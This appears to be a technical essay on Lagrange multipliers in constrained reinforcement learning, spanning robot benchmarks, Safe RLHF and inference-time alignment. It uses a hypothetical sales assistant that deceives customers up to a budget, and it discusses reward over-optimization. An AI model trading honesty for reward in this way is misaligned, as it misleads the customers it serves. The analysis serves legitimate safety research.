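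Pandit and colleagues prove a guarantee that an engineer can apply without knowing the enforcing weight. If no reward is larger than R_max in absolute value, and λ is at least R_max/ε, then the optimal policy exceeds the budget by at most ε. They argue that a policy further over budget would incur a penalty larger than any reward it could earn, so its score would be below zero, while the best policy within the budget would score at least zero. That last step assumes the best permitted policy's reward isn't negative. But the theorem allows rewards from −R_max to R_max, and in that case λ has to be at least 2R_max/ε.

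The guarantee's formula can give a much larger λ than the constraint needs. With a highest reward of 100, it gives λ = 100 to limit the overshoot to one deception and λ = 1,000 to limit it to 0.1, but any λ above 3 would prevent an overshoot. Pandit and colleagues don't use the formula. They chose a moderate weight by experiment, after finding that a weight of 30 made every answer safe by their measure but many less helpful. In theory, raising this kind of penalty beyond the weight needed to enforce the constraint doesn't change the optimal policy, so the lost helpfulness presumably comes from training that doesn't reach the optimum.

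### Changing the units

The sales company's multiplier is in units of reward per deception, so it changes when the unit of either one changes. If the company multiplies every reward by ρ, the training objective becomes

ρR − λC = ρ(R − (λ/ρ)C).

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that multiplying all rewards by ρ leaves the best policy unchanged and multiplies λ* by ρ. If the rewards were in dollars and the company switched to cents, the multiplier would go from 3 to 300 and the assistant would behave as before. Scaling up the constraint reduces the multiplier. If each deception counts as 2 points instead of 1 and the budget rises from 5 to 10 points, λ* halves from 3 to 1.5.

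Raw weights from different systems are therefore not comparable. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) uses a penalty of 350 for a control task, because 100 was too weak and 1,000 made training unstable. That is about 500 times the weight in the garbage game, but this doesn't mean the control task's rule is stricter or that following it sacrifices more reward.

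The scale of the rewards also affects training. If rewards are ten times larger, λ has to rise ten times as far, but with the same step size η it rises no faster. Stooke and colleagues note that to keep the same course of training when rewards are multiplied by ρ, an engineer has to multiply the starting value of λ and the step size by ρ too.

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) reports that punishments work regardless of their size, which only seems to contradict this. Neufeld trained an agent to play a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts earns points but is forbidden. One of Neufeld's two methods is the weighting used by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. An engineer who sets the weight after the punishment can cancel out any change in the punishment, since doubling the punishment halves the weight needed. The other method ranks compliance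 above the game score, so it has no exchange rate to rescale.

### Multipliers that training rescales

A large λ makes the whole objective large, which can cause excessive changes to the network in a single step. Stooke and colleagues therefore divide the objective by 1 + λ:

(R − λC) / (1 + λ) = (1 − u)R − uC, where u = λ/(1 + λ).

For a given λ, the division doesn't change which policy is best. The *effective weight* u lies between 0 and 1, and λ = 3 gives u = 0.75. Pandit and colleagues note that Safe RLHF, an earlier method for training language models under a limit on harm, uses the same division.

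Like λ, u depends on units, so a value of 0.75 doesn't mean that the rule has three quarters of the influence over training. If the company multiplies its rewards by 10, λ* becomes 30 and u rises to 0.97, but the best assistant stays the same. The rule's actual influence also depends on how much changes in the network affect reward and cost.

Stooke and colleagues offer a second adjustment that takes this response into account. The gradient ∇R is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises reward fastest, and its length ‖∇R‖ is the rate at which reward rises in that direction. ∇C is the same for cost. They multiply the cost gradient by

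β = ‖∇R‖ / ‖∇C‖,

so that the network changes in the direction (1 − u)∇R − uβ∇C. At λ = 1, reward and cost then pull equally hard. One choice of step size and starting value can therefore serve for rewards of very different scales, as they confirmed with rewards ten times larger and ten times smaller.

The adjustment also pushes the optimal multiplier towards 1, however much reward the rule sacrifices. At an optimum where the rule is binding, the reward and cost gradients normally point the same way, with ∇R = λ*∇C, since otherwise some small change would raise reward without raising cost. The ratio β therefore equals λ*. Because the training procedure already multiplies the cost by β, the reported multiplier has to be 1 for the reward gradient and the scaled cost gradient to cancel.

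In the sales example with a budget of 5, training can adjust the share of conversations that policy B handles. Each extra percentage point adds 0.3 to the reward and 0.1 to the number of deceptions, so β is 3 and the reported multiplier is 1. If rewards were ten times larger, β would be 30 and the reported multiplier would still be 1. To recover the raw price, the engineer has to record β during training and multiply it by the reported multiplier. The result is approximate because engineers estimate gradients from samples, and noise affects the gradients' lengths.

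A similar problem arises in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for fine-tuning language models. GRPO generates several answers to each prompt and scores each one by how many standard deviations it lies above or below the group's average. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) adds constraints to this method. If the engineer combines the reward and the constraint penalties before standardising, the standard deviation depends on all the multipliers, so raising one multiplier also changes the weight of the reward and of every other constraint.

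Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them. This makes training more stable, but they acknowledge that it doesn't exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. The weights now apply to reward and cost measured in standard deviations. If the weights are equal, the implied price of a violation is the standard deviation of reward divided by that of cost, which varies from prompt to prompt. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 6, and cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If half the answers to a prompt break the rule, the cost has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the implied price is 12. If one in ten breaks it, the standard deviation is 0.3 and the price is 20. The same multiplier therefore penalises a violation more heavily on prompts where violations are rarer.

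### Rewards and costs learned from human choices

A sales company can count its reward in dollars. For a general-purpose language model, engineers usually train a second model to supply the reward. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and the engineers fit scores r₁ and r₂ so that

probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

This is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Answer 1's score minus answer 2's score is the log-odds of preference, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability that an annotator prefers answer 1 to the probability that they prefer answer 2. A lead of one unit means annotators prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time, and a lead of three units means about 95%. Only differences matter, so the zero point is arbitrary.

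According to Pandit and colleagues, Safe RLHF learns costs in much the same way, from judgements about which of two answers is more harmful. It also uses labels that mark each answer as safe or unsafe, which are meant to put the boundary at zero. If λ = 3, an answer one unit more harmful than another has to be three units more helpful to score the same. In other words, if 73% of annotators would call it the more harmful answer, 95% would have to call it the more helpful one.

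These units measure how reliably annotators agree, not how much better or worse an answer is. A trivial improvement that everyone notices therefore produces a larger score difference than a major one that annotators dispute.

Annotator noise therefore changes the scale. Suppose annotators prefer one answer 95% of the time, a lead of 2.9 units. If they make a fifth of their choices by tossing a coin, the rate falls to 86% and the lead to 1.8 units, although the answers are the same. A lead that starts at 60% shrinks much less, from 0.41 to 0.32. Because noise compresses large differences more than small ones, it can change which policy is best as well as the multiplier. A switch from dollars to cents would change only the multiplier. Training settings also affect the scale. The reward model that Pandit and colleagues use includes a penalty on large scores, and a stronger penalty would shrink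 the unit.

The zero point of the cost scale can also be wrong. A prompt with k answers has k(k − 1)/2 possible comparisons but only k safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. Pandit and colleagues calculate that with about five answers, a safe answer can get a positive, "unsafe" score just for being less safe than another. Their calculation exaggerates the effect by treating every comparison as between the same two answers. But they also tested Safe RLHF's cost model on 466 answers labelled safe, and it scored 422 of them as unsafe. A multiplier trained against such a cost model would largely reflect the helpfulness lost by avoiding safe answers that the model scores as unsafe.

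They replace it with a classifier whose output runs from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe). One unit of cost is the full range from certainly safe to certainly unsafe, so a weight of 30 in their system has no fixed equivalent in Safe RLHF.

### Comparisons that survive a change of units

The next table shows how three changes affect the sales company's figures at a budget of 5. None of them changes the best assistant.

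| Quantity | Original | Rewards × 10 | 2 points per deception, budget of 10 points | 100 added to every policy's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal price λ* | 3 | 30 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Enforcing weight | 3 | 30 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Effective weight u | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Total price | 25 | 250 | 25 | 25 |
| Average price | 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Marginal price ÷ average price | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
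| Total price as a share of policy C's reward | 25% | 25% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Total price as a share of C's lead over A | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Percentages like those of Svegliato and colleagues stay the same when the reward is rescaled, but they depend on the zero point of the reward scale. For rewards learned from comparisons, that zero point is arbitrary, so the percentages mean little. Dividing the lost reward by the difference in reward between the most profitable policy and the fully honest one avoids the problem. By that measure, a budget of 5 removes 62.5% of what the company could gain by deceiving people.

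A change of units also can't turn a zero price into a positive one, so whether a rule is binding doesn't depend on the units. Within one system, the engineer can compare the multipliers for the same rule at different budgets, as long as the reward and cost models stay the same. In any units, the sales company's marginal price is six times as high at a budget of 5 as at a budget of 20.

Comparing two rules in the same system is harder. The ratio of their multipliers doesn't depend on the unit of reward, but it does depend on the units in which violations of each rule are measured. If λ* is 3 for deceptions and 6 for privacy breaches, and both are measured as plain counts, then permitting one more privacy breach would gain the company twice as much as permitting one more deception. If privacy breaches are instead measured by a severity score from 0 to 10, the ratio depends on how the designer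 defined that scale.

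## Prices measured in simulated robots and language models

In a small enough problem, a computer can calculate the optimal multiplier exactly, so researchers can compare a learned multiplier with it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes this comparison for a simulated factory with a limit on its carbon emissions, where the learned multiplier was about 17% too high. For large neural networks, nobody can calculate the optimal multiplier, so researchers can only estimate it.

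### A factory with a known carbon price

Each day the factory makes up to three units and sells them for 10 apiece if there is demand. Making a unit with dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide. With clean energy, it costs 5 and emits half a ton. The reward is profit, the constraint limits tons emitted, and both profit and emissions are discounted by 5% per day. Without a limit, the best policy earns 273 and emits about 104.5 tons. The emissions budget is 30% of that, or 31.35 tons.

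The problem has only 18 states and 8 actions, so a standard solver can find the best policy exactly. That policy earns 186.4, and λ* is 1.20 in profit per ton. We can check λ* by hand. Switching one unit from dirty to clean energy costs 3 more and saves 2.5 tons, and 3/2.5 is 1.20. At that price the two kinds of energy are equally attractive, and the best policy uses both, choosing between them at random in one state.

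The learning program had none of this information. It started λ at zero, adjusted it by dual ascent, and used Q-learning to estimate from experience how much each action was worth in each state. Over ten runs with different random seeds, λ rose to a peak of about 1.405 and settled at about 1.40. The final policies emitted 28.44 tons on average, within the budget, and earned 178.4. Part of the shortfall in profit arises only because the test runs stopped after 100 days.

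The survey doesn't explain the high multiplier, although it notes that the learned policies never randomise and the optimal one does. This difference can't be the whole explanation. At a price of 1.40 per ton, a unit costs 5.70 in total to make with clean energy and 6.20 with dirty energy, so a factory that had fully adapted to this price would use only clean energy. It would emit at most 17.4 tons, and dual ascent would then lower λ. The learned policies emitted far more than that, so they were not optimal for their own multiplier. Perhaps λ rose past 1.20 while the policies were still adapting, and then barely fell because emissions were only slightly under budget.

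The multiplier was almost identical in all ten runs, but emissions varied. Their standard error of 3.60 implies a standard deviation of about 11 tons, so some runs probably exceeded the budget. A manager who relied on the learned multiplier would also overestimate the profit from one more ton by 0.20.

The most direct way to test a multiplier is to change the budget slightly and solve the problem again. The survey does this for a second example, in which the decision is when to replace an engine and the budget limits replacements to 20% of (discounted) decisions. The optimal multiplier is 6.09, and small changes to the budget give the same slope, with one more percentage point of replacements raising the return by 0.061. The best policy replaces a high-mileage engine with probability 0.41 and has a return of 4.67. A policy that never randomises can't replace any engines within this budget,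 so its return is at most 3.45. A slightly larger budget would not raise the return of a system limited to such policies, whatever the optimal multiplier.

### Eight simulated robot tasks

Spoor and colleagues estimated the return–cost frontier for neural networks by training a very large number of them. They used eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks. In four, a small robot has to navigate, for example to a goal or a button, while avoiding certain areas or objects. In the other four, a legged robot has to run as fast as it can under a speed constraint.

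The researchers trained policies for each task with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. They also compared three ways of setting the multiplier at two cost limits per task. They ran every setting with ten seeds, for a total of 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each. They averaged return and cost over the last 5% of each run and plotted one against the other to get a frontier for each task.

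The price is the slope of that frontier. Spoor and colleagues balance the reward and cost gradients, which pushes the optimal multiplier, λ*, towards 1, so the multipliers themselves are not prices. They report that λ* still varies a great deal between tasks and limits. This is presumably because the gradients are noisy and training is unfinished.

The frontiers have different shapes. When a robot has to move in a circle, return rises steeply with the allowed cost up to about 20, then only slightly. When it has to press buttons, the slope is roughly constant. For the one-legged hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again.

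The hopper's curve can't be the true frontier, which would be concave and so never get steeper. Either training missed some of the best policies or the averaging distorted the curve. Spoor and colleagues suspect that averaging caused a related problem, in which return fell as cost rose over small stretches of the curves for the hopper and push tasks.

They also find that the running tasks have steeper frontiers than the navigation tasks, and conclude that the speed constraint is more restrictive. But they acknowledge that the difference comes from the scale of returns and costs, which undercuts that conclusion. The running robots earn returns in the thousands, while no navigation robot averages more than about 46.

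Their runs with learned multipliers allow a second, rougher estimate of the price. The next table uses the runs with ordinary dual ascent, which had cost limits of 10 and 25 for the first four tasks and 25 and 400 for the rest. The last column is the change in average return divided by the change in average cost.

| Task | Return at tighter limit | Return at looser limit | Return gained per unit of cost |
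|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 42.43 | 41.80 | −0.06 |
| Goal | 6.62 | 22.83 | 0.98 |
| Button | 0.47 | 5.59 | 0.27 |
| Push | 0.59 | 4.38 | 0.23 |
| Hopper | 1,682.5 | 1,682.9 | 0.001 |
| Walker | 3,127.6 | 3,399.9 | 0.76 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,745.5 | 2,940.2 | 0.66 |
| Ant | 3,387.1 | 2,727.1 | −2.23 |

Two of these prices are negative, which is impossible for optimal policies, since any policy that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one. On the circle task, the drop in return is well within the variation between seeds. On the ant task, the standard deviation of return across seeds was 23 at the tighter limit and 1,055 at the looser one, so some runs at the looser limit evidently learned badly. A price calculated from a few trained systems therefore depends a good deal on luck in training.

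The three ways of setting the multiplier λ were a fixed value chosen from the earlier sweep, dual ascent, and PID control. Dual ascent sets λ from the accumulated excess cost, and PID control also uses the current excess and the rate at which cost is rising. In each of the 16 comparisons (eight tasks with two limits each), the best method is the one with the highest return among those whose average cost met the limit.

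| Method | Best | Average cost over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 2 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Dual ascent | 7 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| PID control | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All three methods exceeded the limit in the remaining comparison, the goal task with a limit of 25. Dual ascent's overshoots were at most 11%. PID control overshot by much more on the goal task with a limit of 10, where its average cost was 27.47. But Spoor and colleagues tried only one PID setting, with the rate-of-change term switched off, so this is weak evidence against PID control in general.

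The fixed multiplier did surprisingly badly, considering that Spoor and colleagues chose it after 250 training runs on each task. The average cost was 4.75 on the circle task, where the limit was 25, and 506 on the ant task, where the limit was 400. They attribute some of these misses to smoothing the curves from which they read the multiplier. Results also varied between seeds. On the half-cheetah task, the average cost of 284 met the limit of 400, but the standard deviation was 428, so some runs must have gone far over.

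Because of this spread, they ask whether engineers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. That would make compliance more likely, but the multiplier would then be the price at the stricter limit. In preliminary tests with a different type of learning algorithm, they got frontiers of different shapes, so a measured price depends on the training method as well as the task.

### Multipliers in language-model training

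Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) say that *Safe RLHF* was the first work to combine constrained reinforcement learning with training on human feedback. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small language model that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts. They originally wanted every answer to be safe, but judged this hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average harmfulness score instead.

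Training took three rounds, each with new human judgements and newly trained reward and cost models.

| Round | Limit on average cost | Starting λ | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 3 | −3 | 1 | 0.04 |

Their update differs from ordinary dual ascent. Writing α for the step size, C for a moving average of the cost and d for the limit, it is

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(C − d).

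Because the update changes the logarithm of λ, λ can become very small but never reaches zero, so the rule always keeps some weight. The change in λ is also larger when λ is already high. With a step size of 0.04 and a cost one unit over the limit, one update adds about 0.01 to a λ of 0.5, but about 0.17 to a λ of 2.

In the first round, λ fell when the model met the limit, and Dai and colleagues say this kept the model from becoming safer at the expense of its helpfulness. By the third round, the model was safe enough that training mostly maintained its safety. Over the three rounds, the share of answers that human annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators also found the final model more helpful than the original. The multiplier doesn't account for all of the improvement, because the later rounds also used prompts from researchers who had deliberately looked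 for the model's weaknesses.

Comparing the learned multiplier with fixed weights isolates its effect better. Dai and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost. Weights of 5 or more reduced helpfulness too much, and weights of 0.5 or less reduced safety too much. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, which judged the answers, still preferred the model with the learned multiplier on helpfulness and safety together. In theory, a fixed weight equal to λ* should do just as well. The learned multiplier may have done better because it could be high while the model was unsafe and lower afterwards, or the best fixed weight may lie between two of the seven they tried.

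It is difficult to interpret λ in this system as a price for harm alone. Like most methods of this kind, Safe RLHF penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point. The usual measure of drift is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, K, which is the average logarithm of how much more likely the new model is than the old one to give the answers it gives. Dai and colleagues put half of this penalty in the reward and half in the cost. If κ is the strength of the penalty, training maximises

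R − λC − ½(1 + λ)κK,

apart from a division by 1 + λ. Raising λ from 1 to 3 therefore triples the penalty on harm and also doubles the penalty on drift. Part of what a high λ buys is a model that stays closer to the old one.

Pandit and colleagues add that guarantees for the average over training are of little use for large language models, because engineers can't average the models' parameters. Such guarantees don't cover the model a company would release or the final multiplier.

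Moskovitz and colleagues (2023) used multipliers to limit the reward itself. A reward model only approximates what people want, and beyond a certain score, further increases stop improving the answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes their method as turning this score into a constraint, so that training raises the reward only up to that point. The method passes each multiplier through a function that keeps it between −1 and 1.

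The 2025 experiments replaced this function with a cutoff at −1 and 1, because the function slowed the multipliers and left them high for too long after the model had met its constraints. With either version, the multiplier can't show a price above 1, so when it is at 1, the true price could be 1 or much higher, such as 20.

### A multiplier without training

In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) calculate a multiplier, λ, for a language model without changing the model. Their method, LARA, only has to find λ. It has the model write 20 answers to a prompt and picks the one whose helpfulness score minus λ times its harm score is highest.

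They state the problem as maximising R − κK, helpfulness minus a penalty for drift, while keeping the expected cost C within the budget d. For any given λ, a formula gives the best probability for each answer y to a prompt:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y)) / κ).

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, r(y) and c(y) are the answer's scores for helpfulness and harm, and ∝ means the probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1. Helpful answers become more likely and harmful ones less likely, and a larger λ gives harm more weight.

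Substituting this formula into the Lagrangian gives the dual function

D(λ) = κ E[ln Σ p₀(y) exp((r(y) − λc(y)) / κ)] + λd,

where the sum runs over all possible answers to a prompt and E is the average over prompts. The original problem was to choose a probability for every answer to every prompt. The dual problem is to find a single number.

The slope of D at λ is the budget minus the expected cost at that λ, so D is lowest where the expected cost equals the budget. The slope changes at a rate equal to the average variance of the cost divided by κ, which is never negative. Raising λ therefore never raises the expected cost, so the program can use a binary search. It picks an interval and tests the midpoint. If the expected cost there is over budget, λ is too low and the program keeps the upper half of the interval. Otherwise it keeps the lower half. Ten steps narrow the interval by a factor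 of about a thousand.

The drift penalty makes the probabilities shift gradually as λ changes, so only one λ can meet a binding budget exactly, as long as the answers differ in cost. Without the penalty, the sales company's budget of 10 had a whole range of optimal multipliers, because the best assistant jumped from one policy to another. The penalty also changes the meaning of λ*, which now measures price in terms of helpfulness minus the drift penalty, not helpfulness alone.

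To estimate the expected cost, Chittepu and colleagues collected 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts and reweighted them for each λ. They then randomly resampled the data 10,000 times, calculated λ each time, and used the 97.5th percentile. This took about two minutes. Using a high percentile protects against prompts that differ from those in the sample, but it makes the reported multipliers deliberately high estimates.

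For Llama-3.2-3B, with a cost budget of −4, λ* was 0.6. For Qwen-2.5-3B, with a budget of 0.8, it was 2.0. This difference doesn't mean that Qwen has to give up more reward for safety, because Chittepu and colleagues set the two budgets far apart to account for the Llama model's already low average cost. They also describe fitting the costs to comparisons between answers, which leaves the zero point arbitrary, so a budget of −4 doesn't indicate how safe the answers are in absolute terms.

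Their results for the Llama model at a range of budgets are more informative.

| Budget | λ* | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | None | Not achievable |

The first two budgets leave slack, so the multiplier is zero, as complementary slackness requires. At a budget of −3.5 the multiplier is slightly positive, even though answers chosen for helpfulness alone average −3.503 and already meet the budget. This is probably due to the deliberately high estimate.

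The multiplier rises almost thirtyfold as the budget is lowered from −4 to −4.5, because the budget is approaching the lowest average cost that the model can reach by choosing among its own answers.

The multipliers at two neighbouring budgets also limit how much helpfulness can be lost by moving between them, because the multiplier at every budget in between lies between the two. Tightening the budget from −4 to −4.25 loses roughly 0.15 to 0.42 units of helpfulness (after the drift penalty). This loss is modest, since annotators would prefer an answer with a 0.42-unit lead over another 60% of the time. Tightening it again, from −4.25 to −4.5, loses anywhere from 0.42 to 4.3 units, so an engineer who knew only the multiplier at −4.25 would have little idea how large the loss would be.

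The multiplier also depends on the selection procedure. Chittepu and colleagues advise choosing from at least as many answers per prompt as they used to calculate λ, because the same λ would be too aggressive with fewer answers. They also tested λ in methods that steer the model word by word as it writes. The formula applies only to complete answers, so they treat λ there as a reasonable starting point with no guarantee.

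### Two judges of the same multiplier

Chittepu and colleagues compared Llama's answers to 1,024 test prompts at multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2.0. They first rated the answers with two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The answers at 0 scored as very harmful, and those at 2.0 scored as clearly less helpful than those at 0.6 but only slightly safer. The calculated multiplier of 0.6 therefore seemed right.

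They then asked GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model, to rate the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness from 1 to 10. Its ratings hardly differed across the three multipliers.

They argue that the ratings are flat because GPT-4o-mini doesn't really distinguish the two qualities. Across all the methods and multipliers they tested, its ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. A judge that gives good answers high marks on both scales would miss a trade-off between them. They conclude that the flat ratings are not evidence against LARA, and recommend the dedicated models for testing whether a system meets its constraint.

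This explanation is only partly convincing, because the same judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave higher harmlessness ratings as λ increased when λ steered the model word by word. It can evidently distinguish safer answers when the difference is large enough. LARA picks from 20 answers per prompt that all come from the same unchanged model, so its picks at different multipliers may just be quite similar.

The dedicated models are also not very independent of LARA. They come from the Safe RLHF project, and LARA's own scoring models were trained on BeaverTails, a dataset by many of the same researchers. Any mistakes the two sets of models share would make LARA look better than it is. Such mistakes are a real possibility, since Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model rated most of a set of safe answers as unsafe.

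Both judges agreed that a model trained with Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and safety. Training can evidently reach a better frontier than selection, so 0.6 is the exchange rate for safety only when choosing among answers the existing model gives. That rate is also between two learned scores, and ratings from people at several multipliers would show whether they see the same trade-off.

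## What a price says about the system and what it says about its situation

Suppose the sales company trains its assistant with a budget of 5 deceptions per 100 conversations, and the multiplier settles at 3. It is tempting to reason as follows:

1. The company trained the assistant with a multiplier of 3 on deception.
2. The assistant therefore gives up 3 units of reward to avoid deceiving one customer.
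3. So 3 is how much the assistant values honesty.

Zhao and colleagues report multipliers of 0.004 for their question-answering system and 0.001 for a rival method, and take the higher figure as a sign that their system learned its constraints better. But dual ascent raises the multiplier whenever a system is over budget, so a higher multiplier can also mean that the system had more trouble complying. Zhao and colleagues' system met its constraints only 34% of the time. The rival method also used one multiplier for all its costs, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

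Even the first statement is imprecise, because λ changes throughout training. In *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Tao and Liu, 2026), simulated underwater vehicles were trained to hold a position or follow a path within a limit on average thruster power. The multiplier rose while the vehicles were using too much power, then fell and settled once they had learned to comply. A final λ may not be a price at all. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), one rule, never touching the ground, was impossible to satisfy, and its multiplier kept growing. Even if training did reach the optimum and 3 is the true price, the other two statements don't follow.

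### One rule and one budget, but different prices

The earlier figures fit a simple division of the company's conversations by how much a deception would gain. In 10 of every 100 conversations it would gain 3, in another 20 it would gain 0.5, and in the remaining 70 it would gain nothing. Policy A never deceives, B deceives only the 10 customers where the gain is 3, and C also deceives the 20 where it is 0.5. With a budget of 5, the assistant deceives 5 of the 10 customers in the highest-gain group, so one more deception would gain 3.

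The next table changes the rewards and keeps the rule and the budget of 5 fixed.

| Change | A earns | B earns | C earns | Optimal λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90 | 100 | 3 |
| Deception gains 3 more in the 10 most tempting conversations | 60 | 120 | 130 | 6 |
| The assistant learns a better honest method for those 10 conversations | 80 | 90 | 100 | 1 |
| The assistant gets slightly better at every honest conversation | 80 | 108 | 114 | 2.8 |

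In every row the best assistant deceives 5 customers in 100, yet the price ranges from 1 to 6. It doubles when deception becomes more lucrative, although the assistant is no more honest. It falls when the assistant gets better at selling honestly, which doesn't mean the assistant cares less about honesty. The last two rows show that skill lowers the price only where it competes with deception. Both improvements raise A's reward to 80, but the one spread over all honest conversations barely changes how much reward a deception would add.

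Lee explains this pattern geometrically. At the optimum, the objective pulls the solution towards violating the constraint, and the multiplier measures how strongly the constraint has to push back. A high multiplier therefore indicates a strong pull towards breaking the rule. It doesn't indicate that the rule was hard to learn. Spoor and colleagues make this point about their return–cost frontiers, where a steep slope means that the limit is restrictive, not that the task is difficult.

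The price also depends on the mix of cases. If only 4 conversations in 100 offer a gain of 3, the assistant can deceive all 4 of those customers and still have one deception left for a conversation where it gains 0.5. The price drops from 3 to 0.5, even though the types of customer and the assistant's skill with each type are the same as before.

The price can also stay the same when the situation changes. *ODDO* (2020), which studies how to divide a limited resource, notes that the optimal multiplier doesn't change if the cost functions are shuffled among the items, and may not change if the functions are altered in other ways. If the 10 most tempting conversations used to be about refunds and are now about warranties, the price is still 3, but the company is deceiving different people.

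The multiplier can even vary within a single system. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, object that a single λ applies the same penalty everywhere, which tends to make a system too cautious in safe states and still unsafe in dangerous ones. They train a second network that gives each state its own multiplier, and use those multipliers to identify where the risks are. When a robot's multiplier is higher near an obstacle, it's more natural to say that the obstacle makes safety harder to combine with the task than that the robot values safety more there.

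### What a price of zero can mean

If the company sets a budget of 40, the multiplier is zero and the assistant deceives 30 customers in 100. If customers see through every lie, so that lying loses sales, the multiplier is also zero, but the assistant deceives nobody. The same happens if the assistant learns an honest method that outsells deception in every conversation. Because a multiplier of zero can occur with such different conduct, interpreting it also requires the violation rate.

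Some methods apply a constraint separately to every case, with a multiplier for each. *Everywhere Learning* (2026) shows that a zero multiplier for a case means relaxing the constraint there would not change the best attainable result. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) treats such multipliers as a measure of how strongly each case's constraint shapes the trained system. On this reading, a zero means the constraint made no difference given everything else in the problem, not that the system breaks the rule.

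A system can act cautiously with a multiplier of zero. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) keep λ at zero throughout training and introduce a multiplier only afterwards. The network learns by imitating a teacher that explores less when little of its budget remains and avoids places where it has already incurred a cost, so it can pick up some of this caution without a penalty on cost.

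A zero price should still cause the company some concern. Ramirez and colleagues note that a lower λ leaves training free to concentrate on the objective. An assistant that is honest because lies don't increase sales may never have had to turn down a profitable lie. If a new product makes lying profitable after training has ended, the assistant's record of honesty is weak evidence of what it will do.

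A positive multiplier does not always involve a sacrifice. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a vehicle had to follow a figure-eight path. When trained with a power limit, it used 1,664 watts instead of 2,054 and succeeded in 92% of runs instead of 71%. The limit apparently did not hurt the vehicle's performance, but the multiplier was still positive because their method keeps λ above zero at all times. The vehicle trained without a limit had presumably not found the best policy.

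### Rules that overlap

When there are several rules, one may have a price of zero only because another already prevents its violations. Suppose the company adds a rule that the assistant may make false statements in at most 8 conversations per 100, and that its only false statements are its deceptions. The limit of 5 deceptions keeps false statements at 5, so the new rule has a price of zero. If the company then drops the limit on deceptions, the assistant deceives 8 customers and the price of the rule against false statements rises to 3, even though false statements matter no more to the assistant than before.

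If both budgets are 5, the two rules are the same constraint written twice, and only the sum of their multipliers is determined. Prices of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5 all solve the dual problem. Dual ascent adjusts both multipliers using the same measured excess, so the split depends on their starting values and step sizes. An engineer who saw 3 for deception and 0 for false statements might conclude that the assistant cares only about deception, when the difference comes entirely from how the engineer set up the training.

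### Where the multiplier is after training

According to the second statement in the inference, the assistant gives up 3 units of reward per deception avoided. Something close to this happens during training. In Wang and colleagues' version, each update makes an action more likely if its advantage in reward exceeds λ times its disadvantage in cost, and less likely otherwise. But the training program makes this comparison, not the assistant, so Wang and colleagues call λ a state of the optimiser. When training ends, the program returns only the policy network.

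For one vehicle holding a position, the network has 143,116 parameters and takes about 0.94 milliseconds to choose an action, whether or not it was trained with a power limit. Its inputs are the vehicle's position, motion and target, and don't include a reward or a multiplier. The network could still make a comparison of its own. A large language model, for example, could have learned to estimate what a lie would gain and weigh that against the risk of a penalty. But engineers can't establish this from the final value of λ, and would need evidence from the model's behaviour or internal workings.

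Some policies take λ as an input. In *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Heo and colleagues train a single network to act well across a range of multipliers by drawing a random λ for each practice run and giving it to the network along with the state. After training, an operator can make the robot more or less cautious by changing λ. But the network doesn't always learn the whole range. In a task where a robot had to press buttons while avoiding moving obstacles, the network's trade-offs between reward and safety were worse than those of policies trained by other methods.

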